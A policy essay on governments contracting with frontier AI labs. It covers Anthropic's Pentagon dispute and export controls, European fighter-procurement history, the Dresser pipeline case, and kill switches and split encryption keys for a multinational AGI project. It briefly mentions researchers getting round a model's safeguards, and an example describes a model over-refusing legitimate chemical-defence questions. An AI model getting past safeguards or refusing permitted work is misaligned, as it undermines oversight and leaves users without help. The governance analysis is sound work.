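Two days after that filing, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because it would not let the military use Claude for battlefield management or weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The limits he described are broader than the two bans in the court record. Other parts of the government have worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, although the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on two of the company's models in June.

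### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has also brought in private models. In July 2025, its Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory announced that it would offer Claude to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff. In response to Trump's order of February 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Livermore, told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. The court record contains no separate dispute between the Energy Department and Anthropic, but the department had to follow the president's order.

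The Department of Energy's largest AI program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025. The following month, 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed memoranda of understanding with the department, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Some already had projects with the department, and others had only expressed interest. A memorandum of understanding normally records an intention to cooperate, without obliging anyone to pay or to deliver a model, so these 24 are not service contracts. The department's sample funding agreements, which include rules on who owns the results, are separate documents.

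In October 2026, eleven companies pledged a total of $2.4 billion in free AI and computing resources to the government's Genesis Mission, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The program's members include the Pentagon, which was still excluding Anthropic.

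The pledges consist of computing credits and software access, not cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House did not say how long the credits would last or how it had calculated their value. The calculation matters because a company can value credits at list price. If serving a model costs a lab 40 percent of what it charges, a pledge of $150 million costs it $60 million. The pledge costs less if scientists leave some credits unused, and the lab may gain paying customers among the scientists who use them.

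Money goes in both directions:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the payment buys |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreements, 2025 | Pentagon, up to $200 million for each of four labs | Trial applications of the labs' models |
| Classified-network agreements, May 2026 | Not disclosed | Use of eight companies' AI |
| Genesis memoranda, December 2025 | Nobody, under the memoranda themselves | A basis for later cooperation |
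| Genesis research awards, 2026 | Energy Department, from a $293 million program | Research by teams that often include companies |
| Genesis pledges, October 2026 | Companies, $2.4 billion in credits and tools | Computing and AI for government researchers |

OpenAI's pledge equals the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement, and Anthropic's equals three-quarters of the ceiling of its own agreement. At least so far, the two labs are not doing government work for the income.

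The gifts also reflect a shortage of public money. More than 15 agencies have committed over $5 billion to the program, but its director, Darío Gil, said in November that funding was limiting it. Both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the department, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A project that depended on donated computing could not direct a lab as a paying customer can, because it would have no fee to withhold and the donor could decline to renew.

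### From buying a model to building one

Anthropic's refusal supports Belfield's argument that a private company can act as a check on the state. Anthropic kept its two bans, lost the Pentagon's business and still completed a record share sale in November. It could afford to refuse because government contracts provided very little of its income.

The government's response shows how far its power can extend beyond a contract. A lab could ask for a clause limiting the consequences of a dispute to termination and an orderly handover. This would help, but the clause probably could not override powers that Congress has given officials to protect national security. Labs will have to consider this risk when deciding whether to join a public project, and some may ask for higher fees because of it.

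The Pentagon could look for other suppliers within weeks because several companies sell similar models. Officials running a public project would find it much harder to replace a lab halfway through a training run. None of the published agreements puts officials in that position. They don't let the government approve training runs, own a lab's general model or direct its research. The closest case is Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, but Anthropic had developed the underlying technology for its own business.

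In a contract to build a model, the parties would have to agree on permitted uses before training begins, because training determines much of what the model will refuse. The project could list tasks the model must perform and tasks it must refuse, and have public engineers test it on both before accepting it. If the model refused 50 of 1,000 legitimate questions about defending against chemical weapons, the lab could correct those refusals before anyone relied on the model in an emergency.

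The parties could also turn Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons into a test, agreeing that the military can use the model in a particular weapon only after independent trials show an error rate below a fixed limit. No test would settle the objection to mass surveillance, because it concerns what a government should be allowed to do. If the lab and the project could not agree on that before signing, the project would do better to hire a different lab.

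## Several governments hiring one industrial consortium

A single government that dislikes a lab's terms can look for another lab, but a group of governments must first agree among themselves. MacAskill and Belfield both assume that allied states can reach agreement. A skeptic could reply that the states would bargain over whose companies get the work while the contractor did as it liked. European governments have bought combat aircraft together for decades, and their record partly supports both views.

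### The Eurofighter chain

Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain jointly developed the Eurofighter Typhoon, a fighter that entered service in 2003. An order from one of these governments passes through five levels:

1. The four governments decide what they want and pay for it.
2. NETMA, a NATO agency near Munich, manages the contracts. Its general manager represents the four countries in dealings with the manufacturer, according to Eurofighter Jagdflugzeug GmbH's *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2025*, the company's annual report.
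3. Eurofighter GmbH, a German company, is responsible for developing, producing and supporting the aircraft. A second company, Eurojet, does the same for the engine.
4. The firms that own Eurofighter GmbH do most of the work. They are BAE Systems in Britain, Leonardo in Italy, and Airbus in Germany and Spain.
5. These firms' national plants make the parts. Italy builds the left wing and Spain the right one, and each of the four countries has its own final assembly line.

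NETMA coordinates the program but does not make the decisions. Upgrades need the consent of all four governments, according to the National Audit Office's 2011 audit of Britain's part in the program, *Management of the Typhoon Project*.

### One upgrade, with and without partners

The Typhoon's designers meant it mainly to fight other aircraft, but by the 2000s Britain also wanted it to bomb ground targets. Britain bought this ability on its own for its oldest Typhoons, for £119 million. It sent the first request to industry in June 2004, and the Royal Air Force declared the upgrade ready for combat in July 2008.

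Britain needed the same ability in its next batch of aircraft, but this time it worked through the joint chain. The request went to industry in April 2005, and the companies took a year to make an acceptable proposal. All four governments then had to agree on which test aircraft and equipment to use. NETMA suggested a limit of 40 working days for each decision, but the governments often found this difficult to meet. In early 2011 the companies expected to start delivering in June 2012, but nobody had yet fully defined what the first phase would include.

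The joint upgrade was therefore due to take about seven years, compared with four for the British one. The comparison is not exact, because the joint upgrade was larger. Britain's share alone cost £445 million. But the auditors also found that the partners had less reason to hurry. British Typhoons flew 10,000 hours in 2008–09, while none of the other three air forces reached 4,000.

### Work shares and orders

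Each country's share of the work depended on how many aircraft it planned to buy. The governments first expected to order 765, with Britain and Germany taking 250 each. After the Cold War all four cut their plans, and Germany wanted only 140. That would have reduced its share from about 33 percent to 24 percent. Germany was unwilling to lose so much work, and in 1996 it settled the dispute by agreeing to take 180 aircraft.

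| Country | First plan | Order agreed for production | Work share | Contracted by 2011 | Share of contracted aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 | 232 | 37% | 160 | 34% |
| Germany | 250 | 180 | 29% | 143 | 30% |
| Italy | 165 | 121 | 20% | 96 | 20% |
| Spain | 100 | 87 | 14% | 73 | 15% |
| Total | 765 | 620 | 100% | 472 | 100% |

The later cuts hardly affected the division of work. Jennings reports in *Germany receives final Eurofighter under current programme-of-record* that Germany received the last of its 143 aircraft under the existing contracts, although it planned to order more. Britain had cut its order by almost a third, but a British minister later told Parliament that British industry still has 37 percent of the work, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK industry confirmed for 37% share of new Typhoon builds*. Once each country has its own plants and tools, moving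 work between them is expensive.

If each government's share of the work depends on the size of the order it promises, a government gains by promising a large order, winning the work and cutting the order later. An AI project could avoid this by basing any work shares on the money members have actually paid.

### What the auditors found

Britain's cost for developing and producing the Typhoon rose from £16.7 billion to £20.2 billion, although it was buying 160 aircraft instead of 232. The cost per aircraft therefore rose 75 percent, from about £72 million to £126 million. The development cost more than doubled, from £3.2 billion to £6.7 billion.

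The National Audit Office attributed £2.2 billion of the increase largely to inefficient joint management, obligations to the partners and difficult technology, but could not separate these causes. About £1 billion more came mostly from the cost of capital during delays, and £332 million paid for changes to the aircraft's equipment.

The first aircraft reached the Royal Air Force 54 months late. The defence ministry blamed 22 of those months on problems with the joint arrangements and the other 32 on complex technology. Rigid work shares made the technology harder to manage, so the joint arrangements may have caused more than 22 months of delay.

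This record does not show that Britain would have done better alone, and the auditors did not estimate what it would have paid to develop the same aircraft by itself. Their consultants found that, excluding development costs, each Typhoon cost about as much to produce as comparable aircraft. The early estimates had been too low, which also happens in national programs. The auditors still thought that buying expensive equipment jointly was sensible if the partners could make decisions quickly.

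The four governments got a capable aircraft from their shared contractor. They were much worse at changing their instructions to it, which an AI project would need to do often.

### OCCAR's attempt at a better system

In 1998 Britain, France, Germany and Italy signed a treaty to create OCCAR, a joint agency for buying weapons. Belgium and Spain joined later. The treaty, which appears in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the Organisation for Joint Armament Cooperation* (2007), took effect in January 2001. It gives OCCAR legal personality, so the agency can own property and go to court in its own name. OCCAR can also sign contracts itself, so a company working for it has one legal customer even when several governments are paying.

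Under a principle called *juste retour*, or fair return, each country's companies receive work worth as much as their government pays. In the treaty, OCCAR's members also agreed to stop calculating this for each program and to seek a balance across many programs and years. According to OCCAR's *Policies & Methods*, experience had shown that rigid work shares waste much of the benefit of competition and cooperation.

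Suppose a country pays €1 billion toward a helicopter and €1 billion toward a missile. Under strict *juste retour*, its companies must receive €1 billion of work on each. Under OCCAR's rule, they could receive €1.3 billion on the helicopter, which they are good at making, and €700 million on the missile.

The members did not fully trust this at first. For the first three years, the agency's board had to act if a country's companies received less than 66 percent of what their government had paid toward a program, or if the imbalance across all programs exceeded 4 percent. In the example, €700 million is 70 percent of the payment for the missile, so the board would not have had to act on that program.

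OCCAR changed less about how governments vote. Most decisions under the treaty must be unanimous. A few, such as choosing the director, need only a "reinforced qualified majority", but ten opposing votes can block them and each founder has ten, so each founder can veto these decisions too. An amendment published by the UK Government (2025) keeps the founders' ten votes and unanimity as the default. Members can set different rules for a particular program, and the treaty gives program managers as much freedom as possible in daily work.

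### The A400M

The first large test of this system was the A400M, a military transport aircraft. In May 2003 OCCAR signed a contract with Airbus's military subsidiary to buy 180 aircraft for about €20 billion. The customers were Germany, France, Spain, Britain, Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg. The contract covered both development and production at a fixed price, in line with the treaty's instruction to seek firm or fixed prices wherever possible.

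Politics still affected the design despite OCCAR's rule on work shares. Airbus seemed likely to buy its engines from Pratt & Whitney Canada, but European governments pressed it to use a new engine from a consortium of British, French, German and Spanish firms. Problems with that engine's control software helped delay the first flight by almost two years, to December 2009.

The delay gave the governments the right to cancel. They kept postponing the decision, and in January 2010 the head of Airbus threatened to abandon the aircraft unless the governments paid more. An audit by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the cost overrun at €11.2 billion, or €7.6 billion if Airbus took corrective measures.

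The parties agreed on a rescue in March 2010 and signed the amended contract a year later. Its main terms were:

- The governments paid €2 billion more for the aircraft.
- They provided another €1.5 billion, which Airbus would repay out of export sales.
- They gave up their claims to penalties for the delays so far.
- They brought forward some of their payments.

Airbus's parent company, EADS, charged a further €1.8 billion to its 2009 accounts for losses on the program. Germany and Britain cut their orders, reducing the total to 170 aircraft. Ignoring inflation, the price per aircraft rose from about €111 million to €129 million. France received the first one in 2013, about four years late.

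If the audit's lower figure for the overrun was right, the governments' €3.5 billion covered 46 percent of it, although they hoped to recover part of that money. The fixed price made Airbus bear a large loss, but the governments had no other European transport aircraft to buy, and many of the jobs at risk were in their own countries. Acting through a single legal customer could not make a threat to cancel credible, because the governments did not want to carry it out.

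OCCAR deserves only part of the blame for the A400M, since a single government can also end up rescuing a contractor it needs. An AI project would face the same difficulty if it signed a fixed-price contract with the only lab able to finish the work.

### The British, Italian and Japanese fighter

Britain, Italy and Japan have built on OCCAR's model for the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which aims to have a new stealth fighter ready by 2035. They signed a treaty in December 2023, published as the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on the Establishment of the GCAP International Government Organisation* (2024). A steering committee of the three governments oversees an agency based in Britain. The agency negotiates and signs contracts, turns the governments' requirements into packages of work, and monitors the companies. Only government officials may hold its key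 posts, and its chief executive and directors come from different countries. A country that wants to leave must first consult the others and normally give 12 months' notice.

The agency's main contractor is Edgewing, a joint company owned by BAE Systems, Leonardo and Japan Aircraft Industrial Enhancement. Edgewing is the design authority, so one company is responsible for designing the whole aircraft, according to Taylor's (2026) *Next-generation fighter design work funded under trinational program*.

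The agency signed its first contract with Edgewing in April 2026, for £686 million. In July it signed a second, worth £4.6 billion over 18 months, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026). The three countries are splitting the cost of the second contract equally, as the Russian arms-trade analysts at ЦАМТО report in *Программа GCAP по разработке самолета шестого поколения перешла к следующему этапу финансирования* (2026). In September Edgewing gave an 18-month contract for sensors and communications to a consortium of electronics firms from the three countries, according to WebWire's *GCAP Electronics Evolution receives contract to deliver sensing and communications capability*.

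The agency and Edgewing could not protect the program from one government's shortage of money. Budget problems in Britain delayed the £4.6 billion contract by nine months and frustrated Japan, according to Indian Defence News' *UK, Italy And Japan Seal £4.6 Billion Contract With Edgewing* (2026). Edgewing has not yet built an aircraft, so it is too early to say whether it will direct its owners' plants better than Eurofighter GmbH did.

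### The French, German and Spanish fighter

France and Germany launched a rival program, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. It was to combine a crewed fighter with drones and a digital network, at an estimated cost of €100 billion. The French company Dassault led the work on the fighter, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain.

In December 2022 the partners signed a €3.2 billion contract for work toward a demonstration aircraft, but talks on the next phase then stalled. A German and a French mediator failed to settle the dispute in the spring of 2026, according to ЦАМТО's *Германия и Франция прекратили совместную разработку перспективного истребителя в рамках программы FCAS* (2026). In June Germany and France gave up on the joint fighter because the companies could not agree, Euronews' *France and Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026)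 reported.

Dassault wanted to lead, and Airbus refused to become a junior partner. The companies also disagreed over who would own patents on new developments, according to 24.hu's *Megbukott a közös német-francia harci repülőgépek projektje* (2026). German officials blamed Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, for refusing to treat Airbus as an equal, according to Világgazdaság's *Merznek nem tetszett, hogy csak kispados, sértődés lett a vége* (2026), though this is one side's account. The governments also wanted different aircraft, since France needed one that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a ship, and Germany did not.

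Dassault now plans a French fighter of its own. Airbus may work with Saab of Sweden or join the British, Italian and Japanese program. In June the partners still intended to develop the digital network together.

| | GCAP | FCAS joint fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Britain, Italy and Japan | France, Germany and Spain |
| Who signs for them | An agency created by treaty | The French arms procurement agency, for the 2022 contract |
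| Industrial leadership | A joint company responsible for the whole design | One national firm leading another of similar strength |
| Status in late 2026 | Design work under contract until the end of 2027 | Abandoned in June 2026 |

The contrast suggests that partners should settle who leads before they start, but two programs are too few to show that a joint company is why GCAP has survived. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had personally pressed Trappier to cooperate, without success. Governments may be unable to make a company accept a partner if they cannot replace that company.

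### Would work shares split a training run?

A training run is harder to divide than an aircraft. Spain can build a wing and send it to another country for assembly. In a training run, thousands of chips work on the same weights and must repeatedly combine their results. If each government insisted on hosting part of the run, the chips would have to exchange data over much longer distances, which would probably slow the work. The project would also have to guard several sites instead of one.

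Members could more easily divide the work around the training run. One could build power stations or data centers, another prepare data, and another test the finished model or stage attacks on its security.

Suppose a project like MacAskill's costs $100 billion. The United States pays 52 percent, matching its share of the votes, and the other eight founders pay $48 billion. If American companies receive $60 billion for the training and the machines it requires, the other eight founders' companies can receive at most $40 billion, or 83 percent of what their governments paid. That is well above OCCAR's old trigger of 66 percent. Strict *juste retour* would still entitle the eight to another $8 billion, and they might demand a second training site that the project did not need. In practice, their companies would probably receive less than $40 billion, because Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips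 and is not one of the nine founders.

An AI project would also find it harder than OCCAR to balance work across programs, since it might have only one. It could repay members with something other than work, such as guaranteed use of the finished models.

### Would the members accept one lead lab?

Airbus could refuse to follow Dassault because it had built fighters itself and had the backing of two governments. Few countries have a frontier lab in a similar position. Among MacAskill's nine founding countries, only the United States has several, and London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. The other eight governments would have no national champion to put forward, so they might accept an American lead lab more readily than Germany accepted Dassault. If France joined, it would probably want a role for Mistral, a smaller French AI company.

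But Merz also objected to paying for a project in which Germany would only assist. An AI project could meet this objection by including the other members' engineers in the public team that approves and stops training runs.

The American majority in MacAskill's plan avoids the need for consensus that slowed the Typhoon, but the other eight members would have to accept the junior position that Airbus and Merz rejected. If every member had a veto instead, a single decision could take forty working days, or eight weeks, which is about half of a four-month training run. If the run had to stop for that long, the $10 billion cluster in the earlier dismissal example would lose about $300 million in value.

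The project could reduce this conflict by using different rules for different decisions. Members could agree unanimously on the budget and the limits on dangerous capabilities before the training run begins. A director would then make technical decisions within those limits. Any two or three members could order a pause but not redesign the model.

### Competing labs inside a joint company

To avoid choosing one lab as leader, a project could ask several labs to form a joint company, as BAE Systems and Leonardo did with their Japanese partner. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each owned a third of it, they would still compete with one another to sell their own models.

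One lab might have a secret method that would save the joint company $300 million. Even if the joint company kept the whole saving, the lab's third would be worth $100 million. If sharing the method with its two rivals would cost the lab $150 million in commercial sales, it would do better not to share it. The project could pay for the method separately, but only if it knew the method existed.

The labs might also keep their best researchers in-house and send the joint company people who were good at learning from the others. Each lab would have a reason to argue for the type of model and chips it already used. Google, for example, designs its own chips and would benefit if the joint company adopted them. Disputes over who owned improvements could be worse than those between Dassault and Airbus, because a lab can reuse an improvement so quickly.

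Aircraft makers have the same incentives, but a government usually decides whether a fighter gets built, so a firm that spoils a joint program may have no fighter to sell. If a joint project failed, a frontier lab could still train models for its other customers. A joint company of labs would therefore work best if its owners had to stop any frontier training that competed with it, as MacAskill's plan would require, or if they transferred their best teams to it for several years.

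Otherwise, the project would probably do better to hire one lab to train the model and give its rivals separate contracts for work that does not require sharing their methods. One rival could build the security systems, and another could adapt the finished model for hospitals. The project would lose whatever the labs might have discovered together, but the lead lab would not have to wait for its competitors' consent.

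## Which government a contractor must obey

Even if the members of a joint project agreed on a lab and on every instruction they gave it, the lab's home state could forbid it to comply. MacAskill and Belfield both accept a leading role for the United States, but they expect the other members to have real influence. A skeptic can reply that this influence would last only as long as Washington allowed it. Key (2026) warns in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that Britain and similar countries could depend on contracts with American companies and still lose access to some of those companies' technology.

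### Powers that a home state keeps

Most frontier labs are American, so the examples here come from American law:

| Power | What the US government can do | Project instruction it could override |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Require a license before weights, code or know-how go abroad, or to a foreigner inside the country | Copy the weights to a site in Britain |
| Priority orders | Make a company fill defense orders before others | Reserve 100,000 chips for the next training run |
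| Security clearances | Refuse or withdraw a person's access to classified work | Let a Japanese engineer inspect the logs |
| Secrecy orders | Forbid disclosure of an invention in a patent application; classify information the government owns or controls | Explain a new training method to every member |
| Limits on foreign ownership and control | Block a foreign investment, or make a company shield secret work from foreign owners | Give members seats on the lab's board |
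| Compelled disclosure | Demand data that an American company controls, even if it stores the data abroad | Keep Germany's test results confidential |

The Defense Production Act also protects a company from damages if it breaks one contract to obey an order under the act. If the Pentagon took chips that a lab had reserved for the project, the project probably could not make the lab pay for the delay.

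A project cannot keep its records private just by storing them in several countries. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, has warned that American authorities can demand data that Amazon and Microsoft store in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. A court can sometimes forbid the company from telling its customer about the demand.

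The other members have similar powers over people and companies in their own territory. Google DeepMind's researchers in London must obey British law, while their parent company must obey American law. The two governments could therefore give them opposite orders, as the American and French governments did to a French factory in 1982.

### Dresser and the Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s, West European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made oil and gas equipment under American licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

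One of those subsidiaries, Dresser France, had agreed to supply compressors. It was a French company, but Dresser Industries of Dallas owned almost all of it through a holding company in Liechtenstein. The US government forbade it to ship the compressors, and in August the French government ordered it to ship them. On August 23, according to an order by Judge Green, Dresser asked an American court to prevent penalties. Another judge cleared the way for the penalties, according to *US readies pipeline penalties* in The Christian Science Monitor. Dresser France obeyed the French government, and the US Commerce Department banned it from buying any American goods or services.

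The governments disagreed about who had jurisdiction. Since the early 1950s the United States had required foreign buyers of its technology to accept its rules on resale, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it could argue that the companies had agreed to obey. The Christian Science Monitor's *The pipeline quagmire* put forward the opposing view, that the companies were foreign and outside American jurisdiction. In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned subsidiary to deliver its equipment despite the ban.

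Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982. France was able to enforce its order because the factory and the compressors were on French soil, but the dispute hurt Dresser France. An AI lab that lost access to American chips and software in the same way might have to stop almost all work.

### Germany and the Saudi Typhoons

A country that makes only part of a product can also block its export. Germany, for example, builds the center fuselage of the Eurofighter Typhoon. In March 2018, Britain and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum about a sale of 48 more Typhoons, just after Germany's new coalition had agreed to restrict arms exports to countries fighting in Yemen. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi that October. It later relaxed some restrictions on jointly made equipment, but in July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz still ruled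 out an early decision on the new Typhoons.

Germany dropped its objection in January 2024. Its foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, said that Saudi Arabia was helping to protect Israel by shooting down missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. Britain had pressed Germany to change its position but could not force it to license the parts, and replacing the German plant would have been slow and expensive.

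An AI project would also depend on states other than its lab's home state. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse to license their export. Such vetoes are not always harmful. Germany blocked a sale of Typhoon fighter jets to Saudi Arabia, which might have used them to bomb Yemen. If the project's members want the power to block a dangerous sale, they should write it into the project's rules, so that everyone knows in advance who has it.

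### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organizations could use it to find and repair security flaws.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an order, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a license to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

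Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might use Anthropic's models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could find the same security flaws.

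On June 26 the government relaxed the controls to let approved organizations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

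Fable returned worldwide on July 1. American organizations regained Mythos first, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for foreign partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Key points out that the disruption in Britain was small because Fable had been available for only a few days. If a hospital system or a public research program had relied on it for a year, the same order could have done much more damage.

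The government's legal authority for the order was doubtful. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Anthropic had obeyed within hours, so the order took full effect before any court could review it.

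France could order Dresser to load a ship because the factory was in France. Foreign users had no similar recourse, since a government such as Britain's could not compel service from servers in the United States. A member that receives only remote access to a project's model would be equally unable to compel service.

The same problem affects foreign safety testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, and ITPro could not confirm why (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that later that month the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, "because they're American companies".

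Washington reversed this policy in October after British lobbying. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, was confident that the institute could now test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The treaty for a joint project should give foreign inspectors a right of access, so that they do not depend on the host government's goodwill.

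### What treaties and contracts can bind

Members can use a treaty to give the project's own organization immunities, so that police cannot search its offices or seize its files. Such immunities normally protect the organization and its officials but not a private contractor, so the treaty would have to cover the lab's work explicitly. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute. The other members could call this a breach of international law, but an American court would still apply the statute.

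A host-state agreement sets out what the country hosting a site must provide or permit, such as visas for foreign engineers. The United States has had one with the United Nations since 1947, but it still refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, but a project could not move a data center so easily.

The home state could issue export licenses before work starts, naming the sites, staff and files they cover. A lab with such licenses would not have to shut out its foreign engineers whenever it finished a new model. American officials can normally suspend or revoke a license without notice. That would stop further transfers of weights, but officials could not recall a copy already in Britain, so members should use a license early.

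Members could also create the contractor by treaty, so that it has no ordinary state of incorporation. European governments did this in 1957 with Eurochemic, a company for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Its founding convention took precedence over the law of Belgium, where it operated. An AI company of this kind would still employ Americans, who remain subject to American law. American export rules can also continue to apply to technology after a foreign company acquires it, as they did with the pipeline suppliers.

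The parties could send disputes to arbitration in a neutral country. Courts in more than 170 countries will generally enforce an award of money against a company. But an award cannot restart a training run. A lab that obeyed its government might also escape liability under a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) advised lawyers to reconsider these clauses.

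The treaty could instead make the home state compensate the other members whenever its orders interrupt the work. This might discourage careless orders, such as a sudden ban on foreign staff. But a government that believed its security was at stake would probably still give the order, then either pay or refuse and accept the diplomatic damage.

### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill's plan relies on kill switches and divided model weights to guard against an American takeover. In the version that Forethought published, half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to the kill switches. If dividing the weights proved technically feasible, six of those countries would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

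One way to do this is to divide the encryption key. In a simple version for three founders, any two of whom can recover the key, suppose the key is 7 and the project draws the line:

y = 7 + 3x

The project gives the founders the points at x = 1, 2 and 3, where y is 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, which gives y = 7 at x = 0, but a single point lies on countless lines. To require six founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems also use a form of arithmetic in which five points reveal nothing about the key.

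The United States could not decrypt a stored copy of the weights by itself. But chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, so those would be in American data centers whenever the project trained or used the model there. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it reaches the processor, which would stop an ordinary administrator from copying it. However, a state that controlled the building could take the machines apart and press for help from the American companies that designed them.

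A kill switch that sends a stop command has a similar weakness, because whoever holds the site can cut the cable. Bostrom's version is harder to defeat because the machines run only while enough countries keep approving, so cutting the cable would stop them. To keep using the model, the host would have to alter the chips or move the weights to other computers. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the United States has many data centers outside any such project. Losing the foreign half of the computers might double the time needed for the next training run, but Washington would still have any model it had already copied.

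Shared switches also create a risk of wrongful shutdown. If each of nine founders could stop the data centers alone, and each had an independent 2 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake or after a break-in, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown each year would be about 17 percent. The project could require three founders to act together, but a home state that wanted to keep the machines running would then have to win over fewer governments.

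These safeguards would be more useful if Washington merely cut off foreign access. The other eight founders could decrypt the weights without Washington, since decryption requires only six founders, and run the model at their own sites. But they would also need engineers who understood the system. If most of the staff were American and their government forbade them to help, the foreign computers might sit idle. The project should therefore train a full team at a site outside the United States and have it regularly run the model without American help.

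### Dominance as the price of joining

MacAskill does not expect the United States to become an ordinary member. He puts half the computers there partly because the country would otherwise be less likely to join. On this argument, allies have to accept American dominance to get American participation, and they should compare his plan with an American project in which they would have no say.

The history of Intelsat, which MacAskill uses as his model, supports him. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology. In 1964 they accepted interim terms that favored the United States, in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and moved management from an American company to Intelsat itself.

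Waiting to renegotiate would be riskier for AI than it was for satellites. A global satellite system needed ground stations in other countries, so the United States still had a reason to cooperate when the interim terms ended. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the interim terms could last until 2045 or five years after AGI is developed, whichever comes first. By then, a government that controlled AGI might need very little from its partners.

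The allies' strongest threats, such as withholding chipmaking machines, would work slowly because the chips already in American data centers would keep running. The allies should therefore bargain hardest before the first large training run, while Washington still wants their money, engineers and equipment. Computers in their own countries and a team able to run the model would be worth more to them than a promise of better terms later.
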